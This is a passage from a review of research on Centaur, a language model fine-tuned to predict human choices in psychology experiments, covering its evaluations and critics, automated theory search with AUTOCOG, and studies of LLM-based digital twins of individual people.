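Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on CogBench, a set of psychology experiments for language models. Centaur was closer than Llama to the human results on all ten measures of behaviour, and five of the differences were statistically significant. Its scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests stayed about the same as Llama's.

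### Response times

Centaur never saw how long participants took to answer. But an old finding called Hick's law links response time to uncertainty, which a model's probabilities can measure. The usual measure is entropy, calculated for a set of options as

entropy = −(the sum over all options of p × ln p)

where p is the probability of each option. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69, and a 95% to 5% split has one of 0.20. If Centaur is unsure what people will do in a situation, the people themselves should take longer to decide.

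The team tested this on nearly 4 million response times. For each kind of model, they fitted a regression that predicted the logarithm of the response time from the logarithm of the model's entropy. The regression explained 87% of the variance with Centaur's entropies, 77% with the specialised models' and 75% with Llama's. These percentages are conditional R² values, which include variance explained by differences between groups in the data, such as some participants being slower overall. Entropy alone therefore explains less than 87%, and the gap between the models is more informative than the total.

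### Comparing Centaur with brain scans

Binz and colleagues then fitted regressions to two existing sets of fMRI recordings to test whether training on behaviour had made Centaur's internal states more useful for predicting brain activity.

The first set came from 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task, with cover stories that were not in Psych-101. The team saved Centaur's internal states just before each choice and after each reward. They fitted the regression on two blocks of scanning and tested it on a third. Centaur's states predicted brain activity better than Llama's at every layer they compared (p ≤ 0.001 for each), and both predicted it better than the variables of a specialised cognitive model.

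The best predictions were in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press the buttons. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the result may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts which button a person will press. Centaur also predicted activity in the accumbens better than Llama did, which is harder to explain by button presses because that region responds to unexpected rewards.

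The second set came from five people who read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner. Reading has little to do with the experiments in Psych-101, and this set was used mainly to check whether fine-tuning had damaged Llama's existing match with the brain's language regions. Pooled over all layers, the correlation between predicted and measured activity rose by 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), though no single layer showed a significant gain. This is good evidence that fine-tuning did no harm, but the increase is too small to be good evidence that Centaur became more brain-like in general.

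### Using Centaur to find a simpler model

Researchers can use Centaur to find where their own theories fall short, even if nobody understands how it makes its predictions. Binz and colleagues demonstrated this using an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had each rated both products as good or bad.

The team first gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, another language model, and asked it to describe how people were choosing. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this rule into equations and scored them by the Akaike information criterion, a measure of error that penalises extra parameters. The rule scored 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur's 72.5.

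The researchers then looked at the ten responses where Centaur's prediction beat the rule's by the most. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new model scored 71.7, which was as accurate as Centaur, and people can understand how it works. This method normally needs a very large dataset because researchers have to train the predictive model from scratch, but this experiment had fewer than 100 participants.

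### More data and smaller models

Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101, came out in May 2026. It has 208,021 participants, about 3.5 times as many as Psych-101, and 25.9 million responses, about 2.4 times as many. It covers more countries and includes more children and older adults. Many records include the participant's age, nationality or questionnaire scores.

Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 to compare how well ordinary language models predict people. Base models almost always did better than the assistants built from them, whether the extra training was for following instructions (d = 0.11), step-by-step reasoning (0.14) or handling images (0.07). In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models improved. Overconfidence can't fully explain the gap, because the assistants also predicted the choice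 people made less often, which overconfidence alone wouldn't cause. Reasoning tasks were among the worst affected, which makes sense if the extra training replaces common human errors with correct answers.

Data on participants' age and symptoms have been less useful so far. Binz and colleagues put each participant's details before the transcript as a short interview, including clinical diagnoses where available. The effect on prediction was practically zero (d = −0.02 to 0.02), and it stayed negligible even in studies of development, where age is known to matter. But those models had not been trained on how such details relate to choices. *Toward an automated science of the mind* describes ongoing work to include these details in fine-tuning, so that a researcher could simulate, say, a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits doing a planning task.

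Smaller models can do much of what Centaur does. The original team had already made an 8-billion-parameter version, called Minitaur, which did well on data similar to its training data but generalised less reliably. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. Fine-tuning lowered the error of their eight main models by 0.188 on average, whereas going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters within one model family lowered it by only 0.019.

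Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments outside Psych-101. The same eight models had errors from 0.788 to 1.033 there, compared with 0.509 to 0.537 on familiar experiments, and the largest model in each family did best. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned one, a base model with 14 billion parameters. Centaur's ability to handle unfamiliar tasks therefore probably comes largely from Llama, and fine-tuning helps most on tasks close to the experiments it covers. More participants in the same experiments would add little, since each doubling of the data brought a smaller gain than the last. Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more, but they did not test this.

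They propose using such models to estimate the noise ceiling for familiar kinds of experiment, but do not claim that the models explain how people choose. Researchers still dispute what information Centaur relies on and whether its predictions amount to a simulation of the mind.

### Following people across tasks

Psych-101 and Psych-201 don't link the same person's behaviour across experiments. A model trained on them can learn that cautious gamblers stay cautious for the rest of a session, but the data contain no direct evidence of what those people do in other tasks. To fill this gap, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people in *Cross-Centaur*. The study used twelve tasks in four categories, and each person was assigned six tasks from two of them. The resulting model, also called Cross-Centaur, predicts a person's choices in one task from their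 choices in another.

Asano and colleagues compared Cross-Centaur with an untuned model of the same size, Qwen3-8B, and with a version trained on Psych-101, as Centaur was. Averaged over eight cross-task comparisons, the errors were 0.934 for the untuned model, 0.943 for the Centaur-style model and 0.885 for Cross-Centaur. Training on Psych-101 thus gave no overall benefit when the evidence about a person came from a different task. Cross-Centaur's lead could come partly from training on these twelve tasks, but not entirely, because the gains depended on giving the model the right person's earlier choices.

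Other groups have moved beyond laboratory choices. Oh and Gobet list models trained on social science surveys, behavioural research papers and social media posts. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and social science experiments. Their full dataset, including test data, contains 288,307 records of people and 1.4 million decisions. Chiron predicted individuals' answers with an average accuracy of 50.4% across 29 domains, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models.

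Chiron's lead over the general-purpose models was far larger in estimating the effects of experiments. On 25 effects from studies outside its training data, its estimates of Cohen's d were off by 0.224 on average, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for the general-purpose models. Errors that large are possible because simulated respondents tend to be too alike. Cohen's d divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread within the groups, so if simulated people vary only a fifth as much as real ones, the same difference gives a d five times as large.

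Ye and colleagues needed individual answers from the experiments to teach Chiron a realistic spread of answers, but this data is rarely public. Instead, they trained it on virtual respondents they had generated to match the published averages and standard deviations. This can correct the spread of a simulated group's answers, but published averages contain very little information about how one real person's answers relate to each other.

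## Does predicting choices amount to simulating a mind?

Most of the evidence for Centaur comes from step-by-step prediction, and a model can do well at that while failing to reproduce the behaviour an experimenter wants to study. In the reversal game, the better and worse of two options swap halfway through. A participant who usually repeats their previous choice but notices the swap after about five trials might pick the better option on 90 of 100 trials and win about 74 times. The repetition rule, which always assigns a 90% probability to repeating the previous choice, predicts these choices well. But when it generates its own choices, it picks the better option only half the time on average and wins about 50 times.

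Suppose a better rule also predicts the participant's switch in response to the swap, giving it a probability of 90% instead of 10%. The error on that trial falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but the average error over 100 trials falls by only 0.02, even though adapting to the swap is the purpose of the game.

### When Centaur plays by itself

According to Namazova and colleagues, a simulated participant should reproduce effects already found in people, across many tasks, while generating every choice itself. It should also work in experiments unlike the ones it was trained on, because researchers would mainly use it to try out new designs. They tested Centaur on three tasks, first having it predict each choice from a person's earlier choices, then having it generate all the choices itself. They compared it with specialised models and with a version of Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions.

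In the first task, the reversal game, the models had to predict the choices of a simple learning program, not of people. This program keeps an estimate of each option's payoff and moves it halfway towards each new result, so an estimate of 0.8 falls to 0.4 after one loss and 0.2 after two. Centaur predicted the program's choices better than Llama did. When Centaur played by itself, however, its 32 runs varied widely and showed only a weak shift after the swap. In some runs it settled on one option early and never left it, while in others it switched between the two as if guessing. Llama behaved more like the learning program than Centaur did when each played by itself.

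The benchmark was a program with settings the researchers chose, so this test doesn't measure how far Centaur is from people. But people usually reverse their choices within several trials of a swap, so the runs that never adapted are a problem for Centaur whichever benchmark is used. Llama may have done better partly because, unlike Centaur, it was trained to follow instructions.

The second task was the horizon task, which had data from 31 people. The experimenter dictates participants' first four choices between two slot machines, and they then make either one or six free choices. People try the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices left, because they have time to use what they learn. They also pick the better machine increasingly often over the six choices. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialised model, although this comparison used only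 six participants. When Centaur played on its own, it did not try the less familiar machine more often in the longer game, and its choices did not improve as much as people's did over the six choices.

This seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, whose main answer to this kind of criticism is their own free-running test. They found that Centaur earned about as many points as people in the same task and explored about as much. Both results could be right. If people pick the better machine 70% of the time at first and 90% by the end, a simulator that picks it 80% of the time throughout will earn about the same. Similarly, a simulator could explore as much as people do on average without exploring more in long games than in short ones. The two teams used different measures, and settling the matter would require scoring the same runs on both.

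Centaur had no training on the third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Participants match cards by colour, shape or number, without being told which rule applies. For example, a card with one blue cross matches a card with one red triangle by number, one with three yellow crosses by shape and one with four blue balls by colour. After each choice, participants learn only whether to keep the current rule or switch, and the correct rule changes from time to time. Centaur was less accurate than people. It more often stuck with a rule after being told to switch, and more often abandoned a rule that was working. A specialised model beat it at both prediction and generation. That model had the advantage of being fitted to other people's data from the same test. A researcher trying a new experiment would have no such data and would have to rely on something like Centaur.

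### Shortcuts in the record of choices

Centaur may predict choices well but behave poorly when free-running because it relies heavily on patterns in people's past choices. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated task information from the history of choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even when its input didn't describe the task, but in other tasks it did worse than they did once the choice history was removed. Binz and colleagues had found something similar in two experiments, where Centaur matched but did not beat the specialised models when it had to predict each response without the rest of the session.

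A model can predict choices better than a theory of the task, even without information about what the task is. Suppose half the participants repeat their last choice 90% of the time and the other half switch 90% of the time. A specialised model with a single repetition setting for everybody can do no better than give a repeat a 50% probability, an error of 0.69. A model that uses each person's earlier choices can soon identify which group the person belongs to, and its error falls towards 0.33 without any information about the payoffs.

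Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this more directly. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best and altered its input in three ways. In one of these, the garden task, a participant presses I to plant a tree or J to reject it, and gradually learns which trees grow best in which garden. The misleading instruction in the table below was to output J every time the marker that precedes a response appeared, whatever else the text contained. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the order as "Please choose option A", which is not the wording in the paper.)

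| Input | What Centaur received | Result against the specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Instructions and the full record of the session | Better on all four tasks |
| No instructions | The full record only | Better on all four |
| Misleading instruction | The order to output J, then the full record | Better on all four |
| No context | Only the letters the participant had pressed | Better on two of the four |

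Liu and Ding published the scores as a chart of differences from the specialised models, with significance tests. Centaur also beat Llama on two of the four tasks when given no instructions or misleading ones, even though Llama had the original text. But on every task, Centaur did significantly better with its original input than with any altered version. It therefore uses the context, as Liu and Ding acknowledge, though they suggest that the original texts may help partly because they resemble its training data.

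They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The three conditions support this conclusion to very different degrees. Removing the instructions still leaves most of the information about the task. A typical line in the garden task describes the tree, reports that the participant pressed J for 0 points, and adds that accepting the tree would have earned 50. A reader could work out from a few such lines what the keys do and what the participant is trying to learn.

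The misleading instruction tests obedience, but Centaur was trained to predict what people did. If a transcript begins with an instruction to press J every time and then shows someone repeatedly pressing I, that person is plainly not following the instruction, so a good predictor should ignore it too. A fairer test would score only the first response, before there is any sign of disobedience, or have Centaur generate its own responses without seeing the person's.

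In the most informative condition, the one with only the letters, patterns in the sequence of choices were enough to beat the specialised models in two tasks. Centaur's lead over those models is therefore poor evidence that it better understands how people approach those tasks. But predicting a participant's choices is different from doing the task, since an observer who sees only someone's keystrokes can't play the game but may still guess the next key.

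Centaur probably learned general habits, such as how people repeat and alternate their choices, rather than memorising its training records, which would not have helped it with new participants. Ding told Live Science that shortcuts can go unnoticed when the training and test data share statistical patterns. Such shared patterns also weaken some of the evidence that Centaur generalises, because a habit of repeating choices would carry over from spaceships to magic carpets, and probably from two slot machines to three. That habit would be less useful in the logic questions, where one answer has little to do with the next, but Centaur still improved on Llama there.

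The Centaur team did not respond to Live Science's questions before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told the outlet that Liu and Ding had not refuted the broader programme, since they tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with its full input. But he thought they had done enough to shift the burden of proof. That seems right for claims about understanding. Someone who only wants to predict the next choice in a familiar experiment has less reason to worry, because a habit is a legitimate basis for prediction.

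### Memory, timing and mechanism

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues looked for human limits that Centaur lacks. The university's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that they found its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's behaviour under simple experimental changes and absurd instructions as "wildly implausible".

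The memory result makes sense given how language models work. Most adults can repeat back a list of about seven digits after hearing it once. Centaur receives the list as text, and the text is still in its input when it answers. Training on human records can teach it how often people fail at the lengths in those records, but nothing in its design forces it to fail at longer ones. It may copy out a list of 100 digits, which a person can't remember just because an experimenter asks.

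Binz and colleagues predicted reaction times from Centaur's probabilities, but only with a regression fitted to human response times. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that Centaur contains no theory of how long any mental process takes, such as stopping oneself from pressing a key. Its speed depends on the computer it runs on. The regression is therefore evidence that Centaur can estimate how uncertain people are, but not that it goes through anything like the steps that take people time.

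Orr and colleagues add that Centaur and the human participants didn't do quite the same task. In the go/no-go task, participants have to respond quickly to some signals and hold back on others. Centaur reads a written account of the task, and nobody has given people the written version. The change of format could explain some of the differences between Centaur and the participants, as well as some of the similarities.

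Bowers and colleagues also argue that Centaur has not faced severe tests, meaning tests that a wrong model would be likely to fail. Binz and colleagues offered a kind of answer in their original paper. They cite an old proposal for a "cognitive decathlon", in which rival models of the mind compete on their combined results across ten experiments, and they count Centaur's tests as equivalent to 16 such contests, all of which it won. But a model can win on total prediction error and still miss the effect that each experiment was designed to reveal, as the repetition rule does. A severe test of memory would check whether the model's performance drops as lists get longer, as people's does.

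Both groups of critics also argue that even a model that matched human behaviour perfectly would leave open how people produce it. Orr and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition". They think a theory of cognition must rule some things out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to recall over time. A language model trained on invented records with those patterns would probably learn them just as readily as real ones. Its success with real records therefore doesn't explain why real memory works the way it does.

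This objection is strong against Centaur as a theory but weaker against its use as a predictor. Training could have produced many different models, but the finished Centaur makes definite predictions that can turn out wrong. Orr and colleagues also note that it has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training data, which raises a concern about overfitting. Nearly all of those parameters stayed fixed during the training on human choices, and the adapters have roughly ten parameters per choice. That is still a lot, but Centaur's performance on new people is better evidence about overfitting than either ratio.

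The two sides also disagree about the Newell test, a list of twelve criteria for a theory of the mind, named after the psychologist Allen Newell. Binz and colleagues claimed that Centaur was the first model to satisfy most of them. Orr and colleagues distinguish what this type of network can learn during training from what the finished model can do, and judge that the finished model meets only three of the criteria, two of them with qualifications. For example, they say that it does not learn from its environment in the usual sense, because its parameters no longer change. Centaur does adapt to the choices and rewards in its input, so part of this dispute is about what should count as learning.

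The two sides disagree less on the central point than their exchange suggests. According to Orr and colleagues, the 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, but the published version made a weaker claim. Binz and colleagues now describe turning the model into a unified theory as the next step. They also partly answer the objection that prediction isn't explanation, since they used Centaur's predictions to improve an equation for how people choose between products until it was as accurate as Centaur. In that example, the equation supplies the explanation, and Centaur only helps to find where the equation needs improving. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) similarly argues that such models, though hard to interpret, can lead to better explanatory ones.

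### Finding theories on simulated data

In September 2026, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* extended this idea by having an automated system search for theories using only Centaur's choices. Several members of the Centaur team worked on it, along with Younes Strittmatter, who had helped run Namazova and colleagues' critical tests. The researchers accept that Centaur departs from human behaviour in places, and they test whether theories found with it still apply to people.

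The system, called AUTOCOG, uses language-model agents to maintain and revise two competing theories. In each cycle, one agent designs experiments for which the theories should make different predictions, and Centaur makes the choices that human participants normally would. Another agent decides which theory fits those choices better. The system then rewrites the weaker theory as new code, either by changing its details or by proposing a different mechanism. The researchers ran 25 cycles.

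The task was to choose between two products, given up to five scores for each, some of which were more reliable guides to quality than others. AUTOCOG started from two standard theories. In Take-The-Best, people use only the most reliable score on which the products differ. In Tallying, they count how many scores favour each product, treating all scores equally. The better of the two final theories combines elements of several older ones. In it, people go through the scores in order of reliability and may stop at one where the difference is large. If no score settles the choice, they weigh them all together.

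The researchers then compared the theories with human choices from ten experiments that were not used in the search. They measured the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing one of the products. The last column gives the square root of that squared difference, which roughly indicates the size of a typical error.

| Theory | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
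|---|---|---|
| Better theory found with Centaur | 0.021 | 14 percentage points |
| Other theory found with Centaur | 0.034 | 18 |
| Take-The-Best | 0.110 | 33 |
| Tallying | 0.161 | 40 |
| Each of two theories found with human participants | 0.018 | 13 |

The theories found with human participants did slightly better, but AUTOCOG had developed them from these same ten experiments. Coming so close is impressive for a theory found without any new human data. However, the two standard theories were fairly easy to beat, because both ignore the size of the difference between two scores, and the scores in this task varied in size. It is also unclear how much Centaur contributed, because the agents could draw on a great deal of published psychology. Running the same search with a cruder simulator, such as Llama without the extra training, would help separate Centaur's contribution from that of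 the literature.

The task also avoided Centaur's known weaknesses. It closely resembled an experiment in Psych-101, except that it used graded scores instead of good or bad ratings. Participants received no feedback, and each choice was independent of the others, so there was nothing to learn from trial to trial and no reversal to notice. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the failures that Namazova and colleagues found.

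A simulator can help to choose between theories even if its numbers are wrong, as long as it is accurate enough to tell the theories apart. Suppose Take-The-Best predicts that 10% of people will choose the second of two products and Tallying predicts 90%. If 70% of people choose it and Centaur's figure is 85%, Centaur is off by 15 points but still favours the right theory. But if a later pair of theories predicts 68% and 74%, the first is closer to people's 70%, while a simulator that gives 75% will favour the second. The search could then drift towards a theory of Centaur instead of a theory of people, and AUTOCOG cannot detect this without human data. The researchers suggest using Centaur in the early cycles and switching to human participants once the theories make similar predictions or the experiments move too far from Centaur's training data.

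Other uses need accurate numbers from the start. Binz and colleagues suggest that Centaur could help researchers estimate how large an effect will be and how many participants they need to detect it. Suppose rewording a choice raises the share of people who pick an option from 50% to 70%, but Centaur predicts a rise to 85%. A researcher who relied on that prediction would recruit less than a third of the participants required, even though the same 15-point error did no harm in choosing between Take-The-Best and Tallying.

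## Can a model stand in for one particular person?

Centaur predicts what people generally do and adjusts its predictions to the choices one participant has made so far. A digital twin is a more ambitious simulation, meant to answer as one particular person would, even about subjects that person has never discussed. Researchers usually make one by prompting a language model with a record of the person, a new question, and an instruction to answer as that person. The record can be anything from a few demographic facts to an interview transcript or, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes, hundreds of survey answers. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so a single model can simulate thousands of people. Researchers can instead fine-tune the model on recorded answers, either from that person or from many people at once.

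### The interview study

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported the early encouraging result. An automated voice interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes and circumstances. They took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

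The first version of the study reported that twins built from the interviews scored 85% on the survey. This score is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 of 100 answers and the twin matches 68 of their original answers, the twin's accuracy is 68%, but its score is 68/80, or 85%.

Dividing by the retest rate allows for people's inconsistency, but it makes a twin seem more specific to the individual than it is, because many survey questions have one very common answer. A later revision of the study, using the 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5, reports figures that show this. The last column of the table below divides each accuracy by the retest rate.

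| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

On this scale, a method that uses no information about the individual already scores 75%. Personal information still brings a substantial gain. The interview twins close half the gap between 75% and the participants' own consistency, and the twins with both sources close two-thirds of it.

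The retest rate isn't a true noise ceiling, either. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 70% of the time, independently on each occasion. They will repeat their previous answer only 58% of the time, but a twin that always says yes will be right 70% of the time. Dividing 70% by 58% gives the twin a score of 121%.

Interviews improve accuracy partly because the model can simply find some answers in the transcript. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated the interview's, but the transcripts still contain the answer to about one scored question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if the transcript shows that someone is a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. Removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

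The twins were much worse at predicting choices in economic games played for real money, such as dividing money with a stranger or deciding whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for twins given only demographics and 0.29 for twins given the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The two-hour interview about a person's life and values therefore did not improve predictions of their choices in these games.

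Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, but only after they had designed the study and collected the data. The interviews remain private, which limits how far outsiders can check the work.

### The Columbia mega-study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins on a much wider range of new questions. The team, mostly at Columbia University, started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans each answered more than 500 questions. Over half of these came from personality tests, and the rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, known biases and reactions to prices.

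The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The studies covered topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy, political donations and the sharing of misinformation. The team registered 164 outcomes in advance. GPT-4.1 received each participant's full record of earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, and answered the same new questions.

The main measure of accuracy was

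accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

averaged over participants and then over outcomes. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The researchers also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation across participants between the twins' answers and the real ones. This measures whether the people with higher answers have twins with higher answers.

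| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the improvement over random answers came from the language model's general knowledge of how people respond. Adding the full record raised accuracy by 0.014 over a model given no information about the person, but by only 0.002 over a model given demographics, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). The record did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

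The twins did not predict average human answers very well either. Their average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, which the team estimates is about as accurate as asking ten real people.

### Accuracy without individuality

A twin can have high accuracy even if it contains no information about how people differ. Suppose four people answer 3, 4, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale. A model that guesses 4 for all of them is off by 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average error is 0.5 on a scale with a range of 4, so the accuracy is 0.875. A second model guesses 2, 3, 3 and 4. It is off by 1 every time, so its accuracy is 0.75, but it ranks the people perfectly and its guesses have a correlation of 1 with their answers.

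The results also depend on how the correlation is calculated. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports two kinds, one across people for each question and one across questions for each person. The second can be high even for a model that predicts the same answers for everyone, because most people agree more with some statements than with others. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study used this second kind, which partly explains why its correlations were so much higher than theirs.

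Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, turned the uninformative guess into a formal baseline that predicts, for every participant, the average answer other people gave to the same question. This baseline was more accurate than the twins in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In the mega-study it scored 76.9, while the best version of the twins scored 75.8. The baseline needs other people's answers to the question, so it can't replace a twin when the question is new. But if a twin scores below the baseline, its accuracy is not evidence that it captures anything about the individual.

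To isolate what was specific to each person, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average human answer from both the real answers and the twins' answers. Across the four datasets, the squared correlation between the remainders ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%. In the mega-study, swapping the twins' answers between participants reduced the figure from 4.44% to almost nothing, so the twins did carry some information about the specific people they were matched to.

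Twin-2K-500 shows that people's departures from the average are mostly not random, so randomness alone would not explain a low figure. Its participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variance in their individual departures from the average was stable over time. Of this, 6.4 percentage points came from people who tend to give higher or lower answers to everything. The other 54.8 points were specific to the person and the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

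The records contained more useful information than the twins used. In Twin-2K-500, a regression trained on the same records and on other people's answers to each question explained 15.35% of the individual variation, compared with 5.28% for the twins. The regression had an advantage because it could learn from other people's answers which parts of a record matter for a given question, while the twins had to infer this from general knowledge.

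Twins can therefore be useful for studying a group even if they are poor copies of its members. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that twins can reproduce average effects in experiments but reveal little about which people respond differently from the average. Statistical methods can correct the twins' averages using a smaller human sample, but they can't supply the missing information about individuals.

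### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues named five ways their twins misrepresented people. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins were too alike. The twins' answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer, on average, to the answers of a model with no personal data (a distance of 0.175) than to those of the real people (0.252).

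The second is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were closer still to those of twins built from demographics alone, at a distance of 0.132. This gap is not conclusive, because people answer less consistently than models do, so even an excellent twin might be closer to another model than to a person. The two kinds of twin were also almost equally accurate, which is a better reason to think that the full twins relied mostly on demographics.

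The twins showed representation bias. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. A researcher who used them to study poorer or politically extreme people would get worse data, and the overall score would not show it.

The fourth distortion is ideological bias. The twins' answers were more likely than their human counterparts' to describe people as fair and trustworthy, and they showed more willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They also showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. The twins' answers correlated less with people's on questions where some answers are more socially acceptable than others, and seemed skewed towards the acceptable ones.

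The last is hyper-rationality. The twins' answers showed more factual knowledge and stronger quantitative reasoning than those of their human counterparts. The twins didn't show the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it lies between two extremes. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a famous published experiment but not in a newly designed one. This is probably because the model's training data included accounts of the famous experiment. A twin's success in classic experiments is therefore weak evidence that it will reproduce human behaviour in new ones.

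Park and colleagues later repeated several of these tests with their own twins. Twins built from demographics matched a model with no personal data on 75% of answers and the real person on only 61%, which is consistent with the mega-study. Twins built from the interview and survey matched the person more often (73%) than the impersonal model (64%). Their answers also varied more, with 87% of the human standard deviation instead of 70%, but they were no less hyper-rational in the economic games.

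The two studies used different models, but a newer model is unlikely to fully explain the difference in results. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better than GPT-4.1. The questions probably matter more. The General Social Survey asks about work, religion, family and politics, which people also discuss in a long interview about their lives. Many of the mega-study's questions had no obvious connection to anything in the record. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about support for policies, the question-specific variation that the twins recovered was 13.4% of all individual variation. On the other 29 questions they examined, it was 0.4%, although people's answers to those were nearly as stable. So a twin may be fairly good on subjects close to its record and almost useless on those further away, and this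 difference won't be visible in a single overall score.

### Imitating how someone writes and reasons

Surveys allow only a few possible answers, so some researchers have tested twins on what people write. In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave models samples of a person's social media posts or private messages, or a profile of a character in a novel, and had them pick the person's or character's actual reply from four options. On a subset that people also attempted, GPT-5 was right 60% of the time and the majority vote of the human judges was right 66% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Models matched a person's opinions and vocabulary better than their tone or memories.

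Copying someone's reasoning is harder to test, because reasoning leaves few records. For *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,422 first-author papers by 217 researchers in artificial intelligence. From each introduction they extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution. They then gave a model a researcher's earlier work and asked it to tackle a problem from that person's most recent topic as that person would. They chose a topic different from the earlier work because a model that only copied familiar methods or phrases should do badly on it.

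Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 on several aspects of consistency with the researcher's thinking, including whether they started from the researcher's usual premises. On that aspect, GPT-5.1 scored 4.16 with no information about the researcher, 4.08 with somebody else's papers and 4.26 with the researcher's own earlier papers. It reached 4.51 only when it received the researcher's other papers on the same topic. As in the mega-study, most of the score came from what the model would have produced for anybody.

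Three doctoral students also judged 100 outputs in each condition. They found that GPT-5.1 successfully applied the researcher's way of thinking in 2% of cases when it had only papers on earlier topics, and in 4% when it had papers on the same topic. For a large Qwen model, the figures were 0% and 1%. More often, the models reused a method from the earlier papers or tried to apply the researcher's thinking and failed.

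These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how a close colleague would do on the same task, or how often the judges would recognise the researcher's thinking in the actual paper. The judges agreed with each other only moderately. Co-authors and reviewers also help shape an introduction, and the polished version may leave out how the idea arose. The benchmark is good evidence that models copy the surface of a researcher's work more readily than its underlying approach, but it can't precisely measure how well they copy the researcher's thinking.

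### Fine-tuning or prompting?

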